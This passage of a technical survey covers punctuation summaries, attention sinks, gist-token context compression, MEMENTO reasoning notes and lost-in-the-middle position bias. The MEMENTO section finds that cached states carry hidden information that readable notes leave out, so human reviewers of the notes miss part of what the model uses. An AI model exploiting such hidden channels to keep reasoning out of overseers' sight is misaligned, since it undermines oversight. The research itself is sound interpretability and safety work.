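| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 42.3% | −1.2 | −6.4 | −7.3 | −3.1 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | 43.0% | −1.1 | −6.5 | −7.9 | −2.7 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2% | −1.4 | −3.0 | −4.0 | −1.6 |
| BABILong, Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0% | −4.3 | −8.6 | −9.8 | −3.3 |
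| BABILong, Mistral-7B | 37.3% | −5.1 | −4.9 | −5.9 | −6.1 |
| BABILong, Llama-3-8B | 38.8% | −2.9 | −5.7 | −8.1 | −2.8 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6% | −3.3 | −4.0 | −4.4 | −5.8 |

Removing punctuation lowered MMLU scores by only about one point. The larger losses on BABILong are consistent with summaries at punctuation mattering more in longer texts, but the missing sentence boundaries could also explain them. GPT-4o's selective deletions were meant to address this objection by preserving the meaning, but on BABILong they lowered Mistral's and Qwen's scores more than deleting every stopword and punctuation mark did. Removing less should not do more damage, so either the scores are noisy or GPT-4o changed something else in the long passages.

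### Sinks that tag the text after them

A token can be important without summarizing anything. Attention sinks, for example, are tokens that draw a lot of attention. The best-known sink is the first token of an input, but punctuation marks can be sinks too. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that sinks work by "catch, tag, and release". Later tokens are caught when they attend strongly to the sink, and its value vector adds the same tag to each of them. They are then released, carrying the tag into deeper layers, where attention can use it to pick out the group.

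A period can therefore tag only the text after it, while a summary at the same period would concern the text before it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer model can solve a small task this way. The input is a list of numbers with a separator somewhere in it, and the model has to average the numbers after the separator. Each number x becomes the vector (x, −1), and the separator becomes (0, −s) with a large s. The match score in the first layer is the dot product of two vectors, so a number scores s with the separator and only xy + 1 with another number y. As s grows, each number after the separator gives it nearly all its attention. The separator's value vector is (0, s), which turns each of those numbers into roughly (x, s − 1). Numbers before the separator can't attend to it, so their second entry stays small. The second layer attends equally to every token with a large second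 entry and averages the first entries. With the separator at position t in a list of length T, the output approaches

(1 / (T − t)) · Σ xᵢ, summed over i from t + 1 to T.

The separator contains no information about the numbers. Wiping it before the first layer ruins the answer, but keeping it and wiping the numbers leaves nothing to average. A pure tag is therefore necessary but not sufficient, as the periods were in the first five layers of GPT-2. Tagging can explain that result, and probably the dilution result too, without assuming that the periods store summaries.

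The evidence from a full-size model is more limited. In one early attention head of Phi-3 Medium, tokens attended to one of two earlier sinks, and their outputs formed groups according to which sink they attended to. Similar groups appeared in layer 17. Zhang and colleagues also compressed the model by 50% with three methods, one of which is designed to keep the simple weight patterns that produce sinks. The three compressed models scored about equally well on MMLU with no worked examples in the prompt, but with up to five examples, the model compressed by that method scored higher than the other two. Tags would help separate the examples, which may explain the gap, but the compression methods differ in other ways too.

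*Attention Sinks*, the later conference version, brings the two accounts closer together. Its probing experiments indicate that tags can carry meaning, such as whether a statement is true. Such a tag is a very short summary that the sink copies onto later tokens.

### Telling a tag from a summary

To separate the accounts, an experiment has to use details that wouldn't fit in a one-word label. One example is the text "Lena moved to Oslo. Omar moved to Lima. Lena now lives in the country of", paired with a second version in which Lena moved to Cairo. Researchers could copy the state at the first period from the Cairo version into the Oslo version and block all later tokens from attending to the words of the first sentence. The answer should move toward "Egypt" if the period holds a summary, but not if it only marks a boundary, because both versions have the same boundary.

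A second run would leave Lena's words readable but replace what the model stored at the period with what it stored at the period of an unrelated sentence, such as "The shop opened at noon." If the original period were only a boundary tag, accuracy would hold, since any period marks a boundary. If accuracy fell, the model would have been using what the original period held about Lena. The team's swap of "Dave is nice." and "Ben is purple." is close to the first run, and its result in DeepSeek favors a summary, though the missing control makes this tentative.

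A single vector can hold enough structure for such a summary. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) edited a network's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object. The network then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". A single label for the whole span couldn't record who was clever. Making the same edit at a period, with the direct route closed, would be an even finer test than exchanging whole states.

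### Relays found by blocking attention

Several teams have used attention blocking to look for relays, mostly in models that take images or audio as well as text. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) separately blocks the connections from the audio to the prompt, from the audio to the answer, and from the prompt to the answer. This distinguishes direct reading of the audio from a relay through the prompt. The paper concludes that the route depends on the task.

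Abhinandan and colleagues found a sign of relaying in work on images. When the question came first, blocking the answer position from the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Extending the block to everything after the question increased the drop to 20.4 points. The tokens in between were probably passing on some of the image's content, although a wider block also does more general damage.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) gives the most precise timing, for a model that chooses among options. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token, and the model computes one score at each marker. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, their fine-tuned version of the model followed the misplaced name in 66.9% of 320 cases. Blocking each marker from reading its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this to 16.2%, and accuracy with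 the original names stayed at 90%. Copying in marker states from the unaltered run undid the effect of the swap from layer 16 on, while copying in description or question states had no effect.

So by layer 16 the markers held the information the decision depended on. But they are a special case, because this model computes its scores at the markers. Training therefore forces information to collect there, while nothing forces it to collect at commas.

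*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies how a vision-language model passes information between text tokens. It identifies 16 attention heads that carry a pointer, a record of what the answer should refer to, from a word about a shape to a later colon. When these heads read values from a different run at the shape word alone, the model switched to that run's answer in 47.3% of cases. When they read values from that run only at the question mark between the shape word and the colon, it switched in 9.9%. In this case, the heads got most of the information from the shape word rather than from the punctuation.

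## Models trained to read summaries in place of the source

An ordinary model can always go back to "Oslo", so what it stores at a comma can be incomplete without doing much harm. Some developers train models that can't return to the source text after it is compressed, so every fact from that text has to be relayed through the summary. Comparing such a model with one that keeps the full text shows how much compression worsens performance.

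### Fifty vectors for 2,048 tokens

*Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) introduced the AutoCompressor, an early system of this kind made by fine-tuning existing models. It splits a document into segments of up to 2,048 tokens and adds 50 special tokens to the end of each. These tokens can attend to the whole segment, and their final hidden states become 50 summary vectors. The AutoCompressor puts these vectors in front of the next segment, as if they were ordinary tokens, and drops the original text. The vectors accumulate, so the fourth segment starts with 150 of them.

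Nobody specifies what a summary should contain. Training minimizes the usual error in predicting the next token, averaged over the N tokens of the document:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log P(token | earlier tokens in its segment, summary vectors of all earlier segments)

The vectors are the model's only link to earlier segments, so training favors storing whatever helps predict later text. Storing a serial number that appears once and never returns helps with almost none of that prediction. To save memory, the team also cut off the training signal after two compression steps, so the model learns what to store mainly from how much each summary helps predict the text that follows soon after.

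The table shows results for a version based on Llama-2-7B. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Earlier text available (tokens) | Perplexity with full text | Perplexity with summary vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| 512 | 5.06 | 5.16 |
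| 2,048 | 4.88 | 5.11 |
| 6,144 | 4.76 | 5.07 |

Perplexity fell by 0.64 when the model could read 6,144 tokens of earlier text, and by 0.33 when it had 150 vectors summarizing that text instead. The vectors kept about half the benefit, roughly what 512 tokens of plain text would provide. But perplexity can't show which details were lost, because most words can be predicted without any particular fact from thousands of tokens earlier.

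### How a gist mask closes the direct route

Most later systems keep the special tokens' entries in the KV cache instead of feeding their final states back in as input. Researchers often call these special tokens gist tokens, a name that Mu, Li and Goodman introduced in 2023 in their work on compressing short instructions. The bottleneck comes from the attention mask, which determines which tokens each token can attend to.

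Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, insert gist tokens at the end of every sentence. With a single gist token, written here as G, Lena's story becomes "Lena moved to Oslo. G She now lives in the country of". The mask then works as follows:

1. Words in the first sentence attend to the words before them, as usual.
2. G attends to the whole first sentence, and to the gist tokens of any earlier sentences.
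3. Words in the second sentence attend to G and to earlier words in their own sentence, but not to the first sentence's words.
4. No later token will need the first sentence's cache entries, so the software can delete them and keep only G's.

Researchers block attention in the same way to test for relays in ordinary models, but here the block is in place during training, so the model can learn to work around it. If the model writes "Norway" because of the first sentence, the information must have come through G.

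Passing information through G delays it by one layer. In an ordinary model, a later token in layer 2 can read what layer 1 computed at "Oslo". With the mask, G collects that result in layer 2, and later tokens can't read it from G until layer 3. Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* that this delay was one reason gist tokens work poorly on longer texts.

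The most revealing test gave Gemma 2 2B as many gist tokens as source tokens, so the model only had to copy, not compress. It still did noticeably worse than with the full text on five of six datasets, and on two of those it did little better than with no text. The exception was a set of instructions averaging 20 tokens. Averaging neighboring states, with no learned compressor, roughly halved the error rate on three of the datasets.

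Correcting the one-layer delay helped only slightly. The team's final design also used separate weights for compression and spread the gist tokens through the text, and it beat both the standard gist-token method and averaging. A gist model may therefore forget a fact because it never learned to copy well, not because its gist tokens were full. The models trained for only one to three passes over each dataset, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

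### Which tasks survive

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic tests in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to compress text in segments of 2,048 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. The best of their three designs spaces gist tokens evenly through each segment and keeps their cache entries. The table compares this design with the same model fine-tuned without compression. Ratios are source tokens per gist token.

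| Task | Full text | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from retrieved documents | 61.7 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 53.1 |
| Questions about a long document | 42.3 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Learning a task from many examples | 60.0 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 36.4 |
| Code completion | 65.7 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 59.2 |
| Summarization | 24.1 | 21.0 | 16.7 | 16.1 |
| Reranking documents by relevance | 38.5 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
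| Synthetic recall | 91.0 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 11.9 |

Synthetic recall means finding exact strings, such as random identifiers, in a long input. Even at the mildest compression, the model lost more than half of its score on this task. Its score also fell sharply on reranking, which requires judging every document against a query and then putting them all in order.

Deng and colleagues describe compression as nearly lossless for retrieved documents, questions about long documents, and summarization. The summarization scores don't support this well, since they fell by 13% at 4 to 1 compression and by almost a third at 8 to 1.

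Ordinary question answering is a poor test of what a summary contains. A weaker design, which puts all the gist tokens at the end of each segment, scored 49.9 on question answering with retrieved documents at 32 to 1 compression, about four-fifths of the full-text score. It scored only 2.6 on reranking and 12.2 on recall, so it had kept almost no exact detail. Many of the questions about retrieved documents come from public trivia sets, and the model could probably answer some of them from memory. Tarasov and colleagues saw a similar split in a smaller model with one gist token per sentence. It scored 1% on recall, compared with 100% without compression, but 36.5 on long-document questions, compared with 37.3.

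Even the recall scores of around 12 may overstate how much information the gist tokens kept. The segment being read stays uncompressed, and its 2,048 tokens make up about an eighth of a 16,000-token input. A model that could recall only the strings in that last segment would get roughly 12% of all the strings right.

### How much one gist token holds

Deng and colleagues tested what the gist tokens stored by training two decoders to rebuild the text that each token replaced. One decoder was a full 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the other had a single transformer layer. The third row of the table gives the larger decoder's accuracy multiplied by the number of source tokens.

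| Source tokens per gist token | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, large decoder | 77.3% | 39.9% | 19.3% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy, one-layer decoder | 53.9% | 19.2% | 9.6% | 5.1% |
| Tokens recovered by the large decoder | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The large decoder recovered about three tokens from each gist token, regardless of how many tokens that gist token had replaced. It probably predicted some of these from ordinary language patterns, which would explain part of its advantage.

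A vector can hold many more than three tokens. Tarasov and colleagues cite work that packed up to 1,568 tokens into one vector for an 8-billion-parameter model by optimizing the vector for that particular text. A model produces a gist token in a single pass, using a general compression method it learned in training, and that method seems to be the tighter limit. The probe also counts only exact tokens, so a gist token that preserved a sentence's meaning but not its wording would score badly.

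### Three ways compression fails

Deng and colleagues call their first failure pattern "lost by the boundary". Perplexity was highest at the start of each segment and fell toward the end, while a model with full attention showed no such pattern. The effect on answers was large. When the team shortened prompts for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, to the last 1,024, 2,048, 3,072 or 4,096 tokens, accuracy was 49.8%, 31.9%, 49.1% and 31.8%, respectively.

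When the prompt length is a multiple of 2,048 tokens, the answer begins in a new segment, just after the model has compressed everything before it. The problem comes last in these prompts, so its numbers are available only through gist tokens. At 1,024 or 3,072 tokens, the problem is still uncompressed. The boundary effect may therefore be the same loss of exact detail as in the recall tests. *DeepSeek-V4* avoids such a sudden change because its 128-token window of uncompressed text moves forward one token at a time.

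The second pattern, "lost if surprise", concerns details that don't fit their surroundings. The team took documents about one person, such as the bishop John Peter Jukes, and inserted a sentence about a "special food" that belonged either to that person or to a "Mr. Tree", who appeared nowhere else in the text. They then asked the model what the food was.

At 4 to 1 compression, the name made almost no difference, with 89.8% correct for the familiar person and 89.6% for Mr. Tree. At 8 to 1, the scores were 50.7% and 35.8%, and at 16 to 1 they were 26.0% and 18.0%. Eight-digit numbers showed a similar gap. Deng and colleagues conclude that when space is short, the model keeps details that match the main theme and drops the others. But the question changed along with the sentence, so the model might have stored Mr. Tree's food and failed to retrieve it. Rebuilding the inserted sentence from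 its gist tokens in both versions would show which happened.

There is a theoretical reason to expect some loss of this kind. *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) studies the smallest error that any method could achieve with a given amount of memory and range of later queries. When attention is precise enough to pick out single tokens, how far a cache can safely shrink depends on those queries. A compressor trained on ordinary text has in effect learned which questions are likely, and a question about Mr. Tree isn't one of them. Keeping details related to the theme is reasonable on average, but it fails when a reader is looking for a sentence unrelated to the theme.

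In the third pattern, "lost along the way", the model starts to copy a long string correctly and then makes errors. When asked to repeat a 32-digit identifier, the gist model got the first eight digits right in 77.3% of cases, the first 16 in 52.5% and all 32 in 38.2%. Three models with full attention each had the same accuracy at every length, so once they had found the string, they could copy all of it. If each group of eight digits had an independent 77.3% chance of being right, all four would be right 36% of the time, close to the observed 38.2%. This suggests that the gist model has a new chance of making an error every few tokens.

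Two changes to training reduced these failures. One added a loss for rebuilding the original text from each gist token, and the other gave more weight to tokens that are hard to predict without earlier segments. Together they raised synthetic recall from 40.6 to 62.1 at 4-to-1 compression, but only from 11.9 to 13.1 at 32-to-1. On inputs of 32,000 tokens, twice the training length, recall fell to 34.9, while the score for learning from many examples rose slightly. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of compression methods, calls this the most rigorous study of gist compression and notes that the fixes narrow but do not close the gap to full attention.

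### Newer compressors

Using more gist tokens can reduce the loss. Tarasov and colleagues' model scored 1, 30, 90 and 95 on recall with one, two, four and eight gist tokens per sentence. Four per sentence still made the cache about six times smaller on average. But placing gist tokens by rule made the model sensitive to formatting. In a test where it learned labels from worked examples, adding a period after each label nearly doubled the score. Without the period, the software that split the text into sentences treated a label and the next question as one sentence, so the model compressed them together.

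Another approach is to train much longer. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained each model on nearly 400 billion tokens, over 100 times as many as Deng and colleagues used. A small encoder model turns every 4, 8 or 16 tokens into one vector, and a 4-billion-parameter model reads the vectors in place of the text. In part of the training, the model repeats compressed passages word for word, which rewards keeping details that would go unused in ordinary prediction. These models offered better combinations of accuracy, speed and memory use than methods that delete entries from an ordinary cache.

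The team also built an agent that skims highly compressed text and can call a tool to reopen any part of the original. This substantially improved its ability to find single facts in long inputs. The compressed text evidently contained enough information for the agent to tell where to look, even when the fact itself was missing.

A third method optimizes the summary separately for each text. In *Latent Context Compilation*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) replace a text C with a short series of trained "buffer tokens" T, one for every 16 original tokens. Their stated goal is to minimize

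E over questions x of D( P(· | C, x) ‖ P(· | T, x) ),

where P is the model's distribution over answers and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. This is a graded version of completeness, because a summary scores zero only if the model would respond to every question as it would with the full text.

The real questions aren't known in advance, so the method trains on two substitute tasks, repeating the text and answering general questions unrelated to it. In the team's tests, buffer tokens preserved more detail than several other methods. However, the main comparisons used only five texts from each public dataset. Each text also needs its own training run of 45 passes over about 4,000 examples, which may be worthwhile for a manual that thousands of people consult but hardly for an agent's history that changes every minute.

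*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* drops its predecessor's heaviest merging, in which some layers merged 128 tokens into one cache entry. It saves memory by sharing cache entries between layers and storing them as 4-bit numbers. The developers present the new design as simpler, so it isn't evidence that 128-to-1 merging lost too much information.

### Written notes that replace reasoning

A person can't read gist tokens or latent vectors. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, trained models to write their summaries in words instead. The models summarize their own reasoning. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering a hard question, and all of it normally stays in the cache.

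A MEMENTO model divides its reasoning into blocks. After each block, it writes a short note, called a memento, with the results it will need later. The software then deletes the block's cache entries, and the model continues from the original problem, its notes and the current block. In the training data, blocks average about 1,150 tokens and notes about 194.

Good notes were hard to produce even for a strong model. The team had a GPT-5 model summarize blocks from 228,000 existing reasoning traces, and a second call to a GPT-5 model graded each note out of ten. Only 28% of first attempts scored eight or higher. Many described a method but left out the formula or intermediate value that the next step needed. After feedback from the grader and another attempt, 92% reached that score.

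The models then trained in two stages, first learning to write blocks and notes with everything visible, then doing so with finished blocks hidden. The table gives accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems. The control models trained on the same reasoning without notes, which separates the effect of the notes from the effect of further training.

| Model | Original | Control | With notes |
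|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 67.9% | 59.8% | 55.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 71.7% | 69.8% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.2% | 74.1% | 72.6% |

With the notes, Qwen3-32B scored 2.6 points below the original model but only 1.5 below the control. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so the notes may have reduced performance very little. Peak cache size fell by about half, from 3.24 to 1.67 gigabytes. The smaller Qwen3-8B had a much larger drop, scoring 7.4 points below its control.

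The notes seem to make models less reliable without making particular problems unsolvable. Given 64 attempts at each problem, models with and without notes solved nearly the same ones. Taking the most common answer from two or three attempts was enough to match the original model's accuracy on a single attempt.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers brought Qwen3-8B back up to 64.9%. During this training, the model began to write fewer, longer blocks, so it compressed less often, and the team had to cap blocks at 7,000 tokens. Peak cache use on the AIME rose from 1.02 to 1.45 gigabytes. Part of the recovery may therefore have come from the model keeping more of the source in its context.

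### What the notes hold besides their words

Kontonis and colleagues' central finding is that the notes carry information that isn't in their text. The model writes each note while it can still attend to the block, so the keys and values at each word of the note reflect the block's contents. The software later deletes the block's cache entries but keeps the note's, which still hold that information.

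Suppose a model calculates in one block that a rent is 900 euros, and the note on that block reads only "rent within budget". The cached states at the note's tokens may still contain something about 900. Those states would then be summary representations, like the ones that form unprompted at commas, except that they sit at words with their own meaning. Information from the hidden block can therefore reach the model through both the note's words and the cached states at those words.

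To test whether the second channel matters, the team ran the same Qwen3-8B model on the 2024 AIME in two ways. In the normal run, the model kept the states it had computed while writing each note. In the other run, it also wrote each note with the block visible, but the software then discarded the cache and had the model process the problem and the notes again without any blocks. This replaced the states but kept the words of each note the same. Accuracy fell from 66.1% in the normal run to 50.8% in the other.

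The model therefore relies on those states, but it is less clear how much of the 15-point loss comes from missing information. The model had trained only with notes whose states it computed while it could still see the block, so recomputed states were unfamiliar to it. It had also never needed to write notes whose text was sufficient without the block. A model trained to restart from text might write fuller notes and lose less. The test was also small, with 30 problems and eight attempts at each in the restart condition, though a 15-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

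To see more directly what the states contain, the team inserted a random five-digit passcode, unrelated to the problem, into the second block of a reasoning trace. They then trained a probe, a small network, to recover the digits from the cached states of three different notes. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

| Note | Could it attend to the passcode? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
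| After block 1 | No, it came before the passcode | 10% | 10% |
| After block 2 | Yes | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| After block 3 | No, the block was already hidden | 26.7% | 23.0% |

A probe recovered about two-thirds of the passcode's digits from the second note's states, even though that note's text was unrelated to the passcode. The third note never had access to the passcode, so any information it held about the passcode must have come through the second note's states. None of the test passcodes appeared in the probe's training data, so the probe could not have memorized them.

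If errors on the five digits were independent, the probe would recover a whole passcode from Qwen3-8B's second note only about 12% of the time, and from its third note about once in 700. In a tiny model that the team trained on made-up sequences, the signal weakened with each further note but was still slightly above chance after seven. The signal also stayed about the same throughout training, while the model got better at its task. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the leak comes from the architecture and is not learned. The passcode results fit that conclusion, since remembering the passcode was of no use to any of the models, but training could still teach a model to put useful information in the same place.

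Neither experiment shows that the model uses a specific fact stored in the states. Recomputing the states shows that the model uses something in them, but not what. The probes identify specific content, but the model did not need the passcode they recovered. Activation patching could test for this directly. Researchers could take two blocks that reach different intermediate values, give both the same note with the value left out, and swap the cached states. If the final answer changed to match the swapped value, the model would be using a fact that appears nowhere in its notes.

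Kontonis and colleagues rightly present readable notes as an advantage over gist tokens. But someone who reads only the notes does not see everything the model draws on when it continues. A log of the full blocks would help, because the hidden information came from text the model wrote. The log would still not show which parts of a block had survived in the states.

Editing has the same limitation. If a person deletes a mistaken claim from a note but the software keeps the states of the remaining words, some of the claim's influence may remain. Recomputing the states from the edited text would remove that influence, but the written notes would then be the model's only record of its earlier blocks. Qwen3-8B, as it was trained, would lose the states that accounted for 15 points of its AIME score.

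## Why information in the middle of a long input is missed

Language models sometimes miss a plainly stated fact even when they can go back to the source text. In early tests, this happened most often when the fact was in the middle of the input. The model may be answering partly from summaries stored at commas and periods, which leave out the detail it needs. If that were the only cause, though, we would expect the worst results for facts at the start of the input, which are furthest from the answer. Alternatively, the architecture may favor both ends of the input, training may reward using them, or the model may find the right passage but fail to use it.

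### How large the effect is now

In *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the list. Accuracy was highest when the document came first or last and dropped when it was in the middle, by more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. According to the website LLM Stats, GPT-3.5's lowest score was below the 56.1% it got with no documents.

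Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on newer models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. They placed the useful document at one of five positions among 20 documents and asked 500 questions per language at each position. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst position when the models answered without first reasoning at length.

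| Model | English | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Most of the curves are still U-shaped, but with 500 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of two or three points. Better models probably explain only part of the improvement. The other 19 documents were picked at random from the same dataset, whereas Liu and colleagues used passages retrieved for the question, which are easier to confuse with the right one. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost only 6.8 points in English, which also suggests an easier test.

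*Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, from Google, reports that on much longer inputs, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions accurately wherever the fact was, even when the input was close to the model's limit. In exploratory results, *Mixing Matters* (2026) found that the effect of position also varies between model families that use different mechanisms to move information between tokens. With ten documents, all the families did well when the relevant information was at the end, but they differed when it was at the beginning. The layout of the prompt could matter as much as the choice of family.

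Accuracy drops more when the text in the middle resembles its surroundings. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a school math problem placed either in the middle or at the end of a long input, with filler around it. In inputs of 64,000 tokens filled with solved math problems, moving the problem from the end to the middle changed accuracy by no more than 6 points for three of four recent models and lowered it by 32 points for the fourth. When the filler was unanswered problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points at lengths from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

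Position alone can't explain these losses. MiMo-v2-Flash, an older model, answered 96% of problems correctly when they came at the end of 64,000 tokens of solved problems, but only 8% when they came in the middle. When the filler was the same amount of Wikipedia and news text, it scored 2 points higher in the middle than at the end. Across the five older models in the study, 76% of wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end. The models often seem to have solved the wrong problem, so the test may measure confusion about what to answer more than loss of information. The test also used only 50 problems per condition.

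The effect has nearly disappeared in strong models when they look up a single distinctive fact. It can still be large when many other passages resemble the one needed, as when a monitor must find one harmful step among hundreds of routine ones. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### How the architecture favors both ends

Theories of position bias usually deal with influence, which is how much the final state at the last token depends on the token at each position. For example, a two-layer model might process four tokens, with each token dividing its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. Token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 gives half its attention to each of the first two tokens, and token 4 gives a quarter to each of the four.

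In layer 2, token 4 averages four states that layer 1 has already mixed. All of token 1's state comes from token 1, as do half of token 2's, a third of token 3's and a quarter of token 4's. Token 1's influence on the final state of token 4 is therefore

¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.52.

Only token 4's own state contains anything from token 4, so its influence is ¼ × ¼ ≈ 0.06. Early tokens have more influence because more states include them.

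In a real transformer, each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. This carry-over is called the residual connection. Suppose half of each new vector comes from the old vector and half from attention.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Influence, half carried over | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
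| Part of the second row that other tokens relay | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The last token now keeps much of its own content, and the curve becomes U-shaped. About a fifth of position 1's influence passes through tokens 2 and 3. Without that indirect path, position 1 would have an influence of 0.20 and position 3 would still have 0.16, so the indirect path accounts for more than half of position 1's advantage over position 3.

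Relays therefore help the start of the input in this example, and the middle does worse partly because fewer tokens pass its information on. The lossy-summary explanation also depends on relays, but in that explanation the problem is the information they leave out. The example can't represent this loss because it tracks only shares of an average.

### From the example to real models

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if information passes between layers only through attention, the first token's influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Real models don't behave this way. Giving the residual connection the same weight as attention doesn't fix the theory, because the four-token example still gives position 1 more than 99% of the influence when it has 24 layers instead of two.

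Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, solved this by estimating the share separately for each layer:

new state = (1 − λ) · old state + λ · attention output.

λ is calculated from the sizes of the old state, the attention output and their sum. Under certain assumptions, causal masking provably moves influence toward the start. Stronger residual connections move it toward the end, as do positional encodings (signals about word order) that favor nearby tokens.

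To test the theory, the team measured how strongly the top predictions of ten models reacted to tiny changes at each input position. The models had 3 to 176 billion parameters. On average, the predicted influence would have to move by 9% of the input's length to match the measured curve, compared with 62% for a theory with attention alone and 60% for one with a fixed one-half share. The team also strengthened or weakened the attention output in six models, and influence shifted toward the start or end as predicted in all 24 comparisons.

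This is good evidence that masking and residual connections shape influence, but weaker evidence about missed facts, because the team did not measure whether the models answered questions correctly. They leave the link between influence and correct answers for future work. Most of the tests also used only 256 tokens.

The U-shape even exists before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, measured influence in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights and inputs of 2,048 tokens. The curve was nearly the same with and without the model's positional encoding. With attention alone and H layers, Chowdhury's formula for the influence at position x, measured as a fraction of the input's length, is

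ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

The result grows without limit as x approaches zero. Elsewhere the factorial makes it tiny, since 1/(H−1)! is below 10⁻²² with 24 layers. Residual connections in real models add terms that don't shrink as quickly, so Chowdhury's description of the middle as a "dead zone" overstates the problem. In the untrained network, the peak was only about 100 times as high as the lowest point. Full training increased that ratio to about 1,000.

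An untrained model can't answer questions, so these curves show that influence is uneven, but not that facts are missed. Low average influence in the middle may do little harm, since most words there don't matter for the next token, as long as influence rises when a question needs a particular passage. Herasimchyk and colleagues found a U-shaped influence curve in the base version of Qwen3-8B, yet position changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy by at most 3.5 points in the English document test. The two tests used different inputs and probably different versions of the model, but the comparison suggests that a model can largely overcome this bias.

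Chowdhury's trained model also had sharp peaks of influence where two documents met, even though no separator marked the join. The measurement can't show whether those peaks come from summaries or from boundary tags.

Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach a more cautious conclusion than Chowdhury. In their analysis, masking can amplify the influence of the start of the input and residual connections can preserve an advantage for the end, but neither guarantees a U-shape by itself. The shape also depends on the model's weights, the data and how the model produces its output.

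### Over-squashing

Over-squashing is the architectural idea closest to a lossy summary. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) defines it as the loss or distortion of information when too much has to fit into a fixed-size vector. The term comes from research on graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly updates its vector using those of its neighbors. If every node has k neighbors, a node can draw on k^l others after l rounds, but its vector stays the same size. Over-squashing can also happen over short distances, for instance when only a single link connects two dense groups of nodes.

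Researchers measure it by changing the input at one node, s, and observing the final state at another, i. When the two are r + 1 steps apart, the effect has an upper limit:

|∂h_i / ∂x_s| ≤ (αβ)^(r+1) · (A^(r+1))_is

α and β limit how much each of the network's two update functions can amplify a change, and the last factor adds up the strengths of the paths from s to i. If few or weak paths connect s to i, the final state at i barely responds to changes at s. The influence curves for language models measure the same kind of sensitivity.

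*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) brought the idea of over-squashing to language models. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) relates it to representation collapse, in which different inputs produce nearly identical states, especially at the last token. If two inputs require different answers to a question but their states are too similar to distinguish, the states have lost information needed to answer it.

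Over-squashing at the last token can happen even without summaries at commas, when the model attends to every word directly and then has to combine too much information in one place. Long distances matter less in a transformer than in a sparse graph, because the last token can attend to any earlier token in one step. Models with gist tokens are different because their attention mask creates a bottleneck, and their poor exact recall is what we would expect from over-squashing.

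### A U-shape that comes from training

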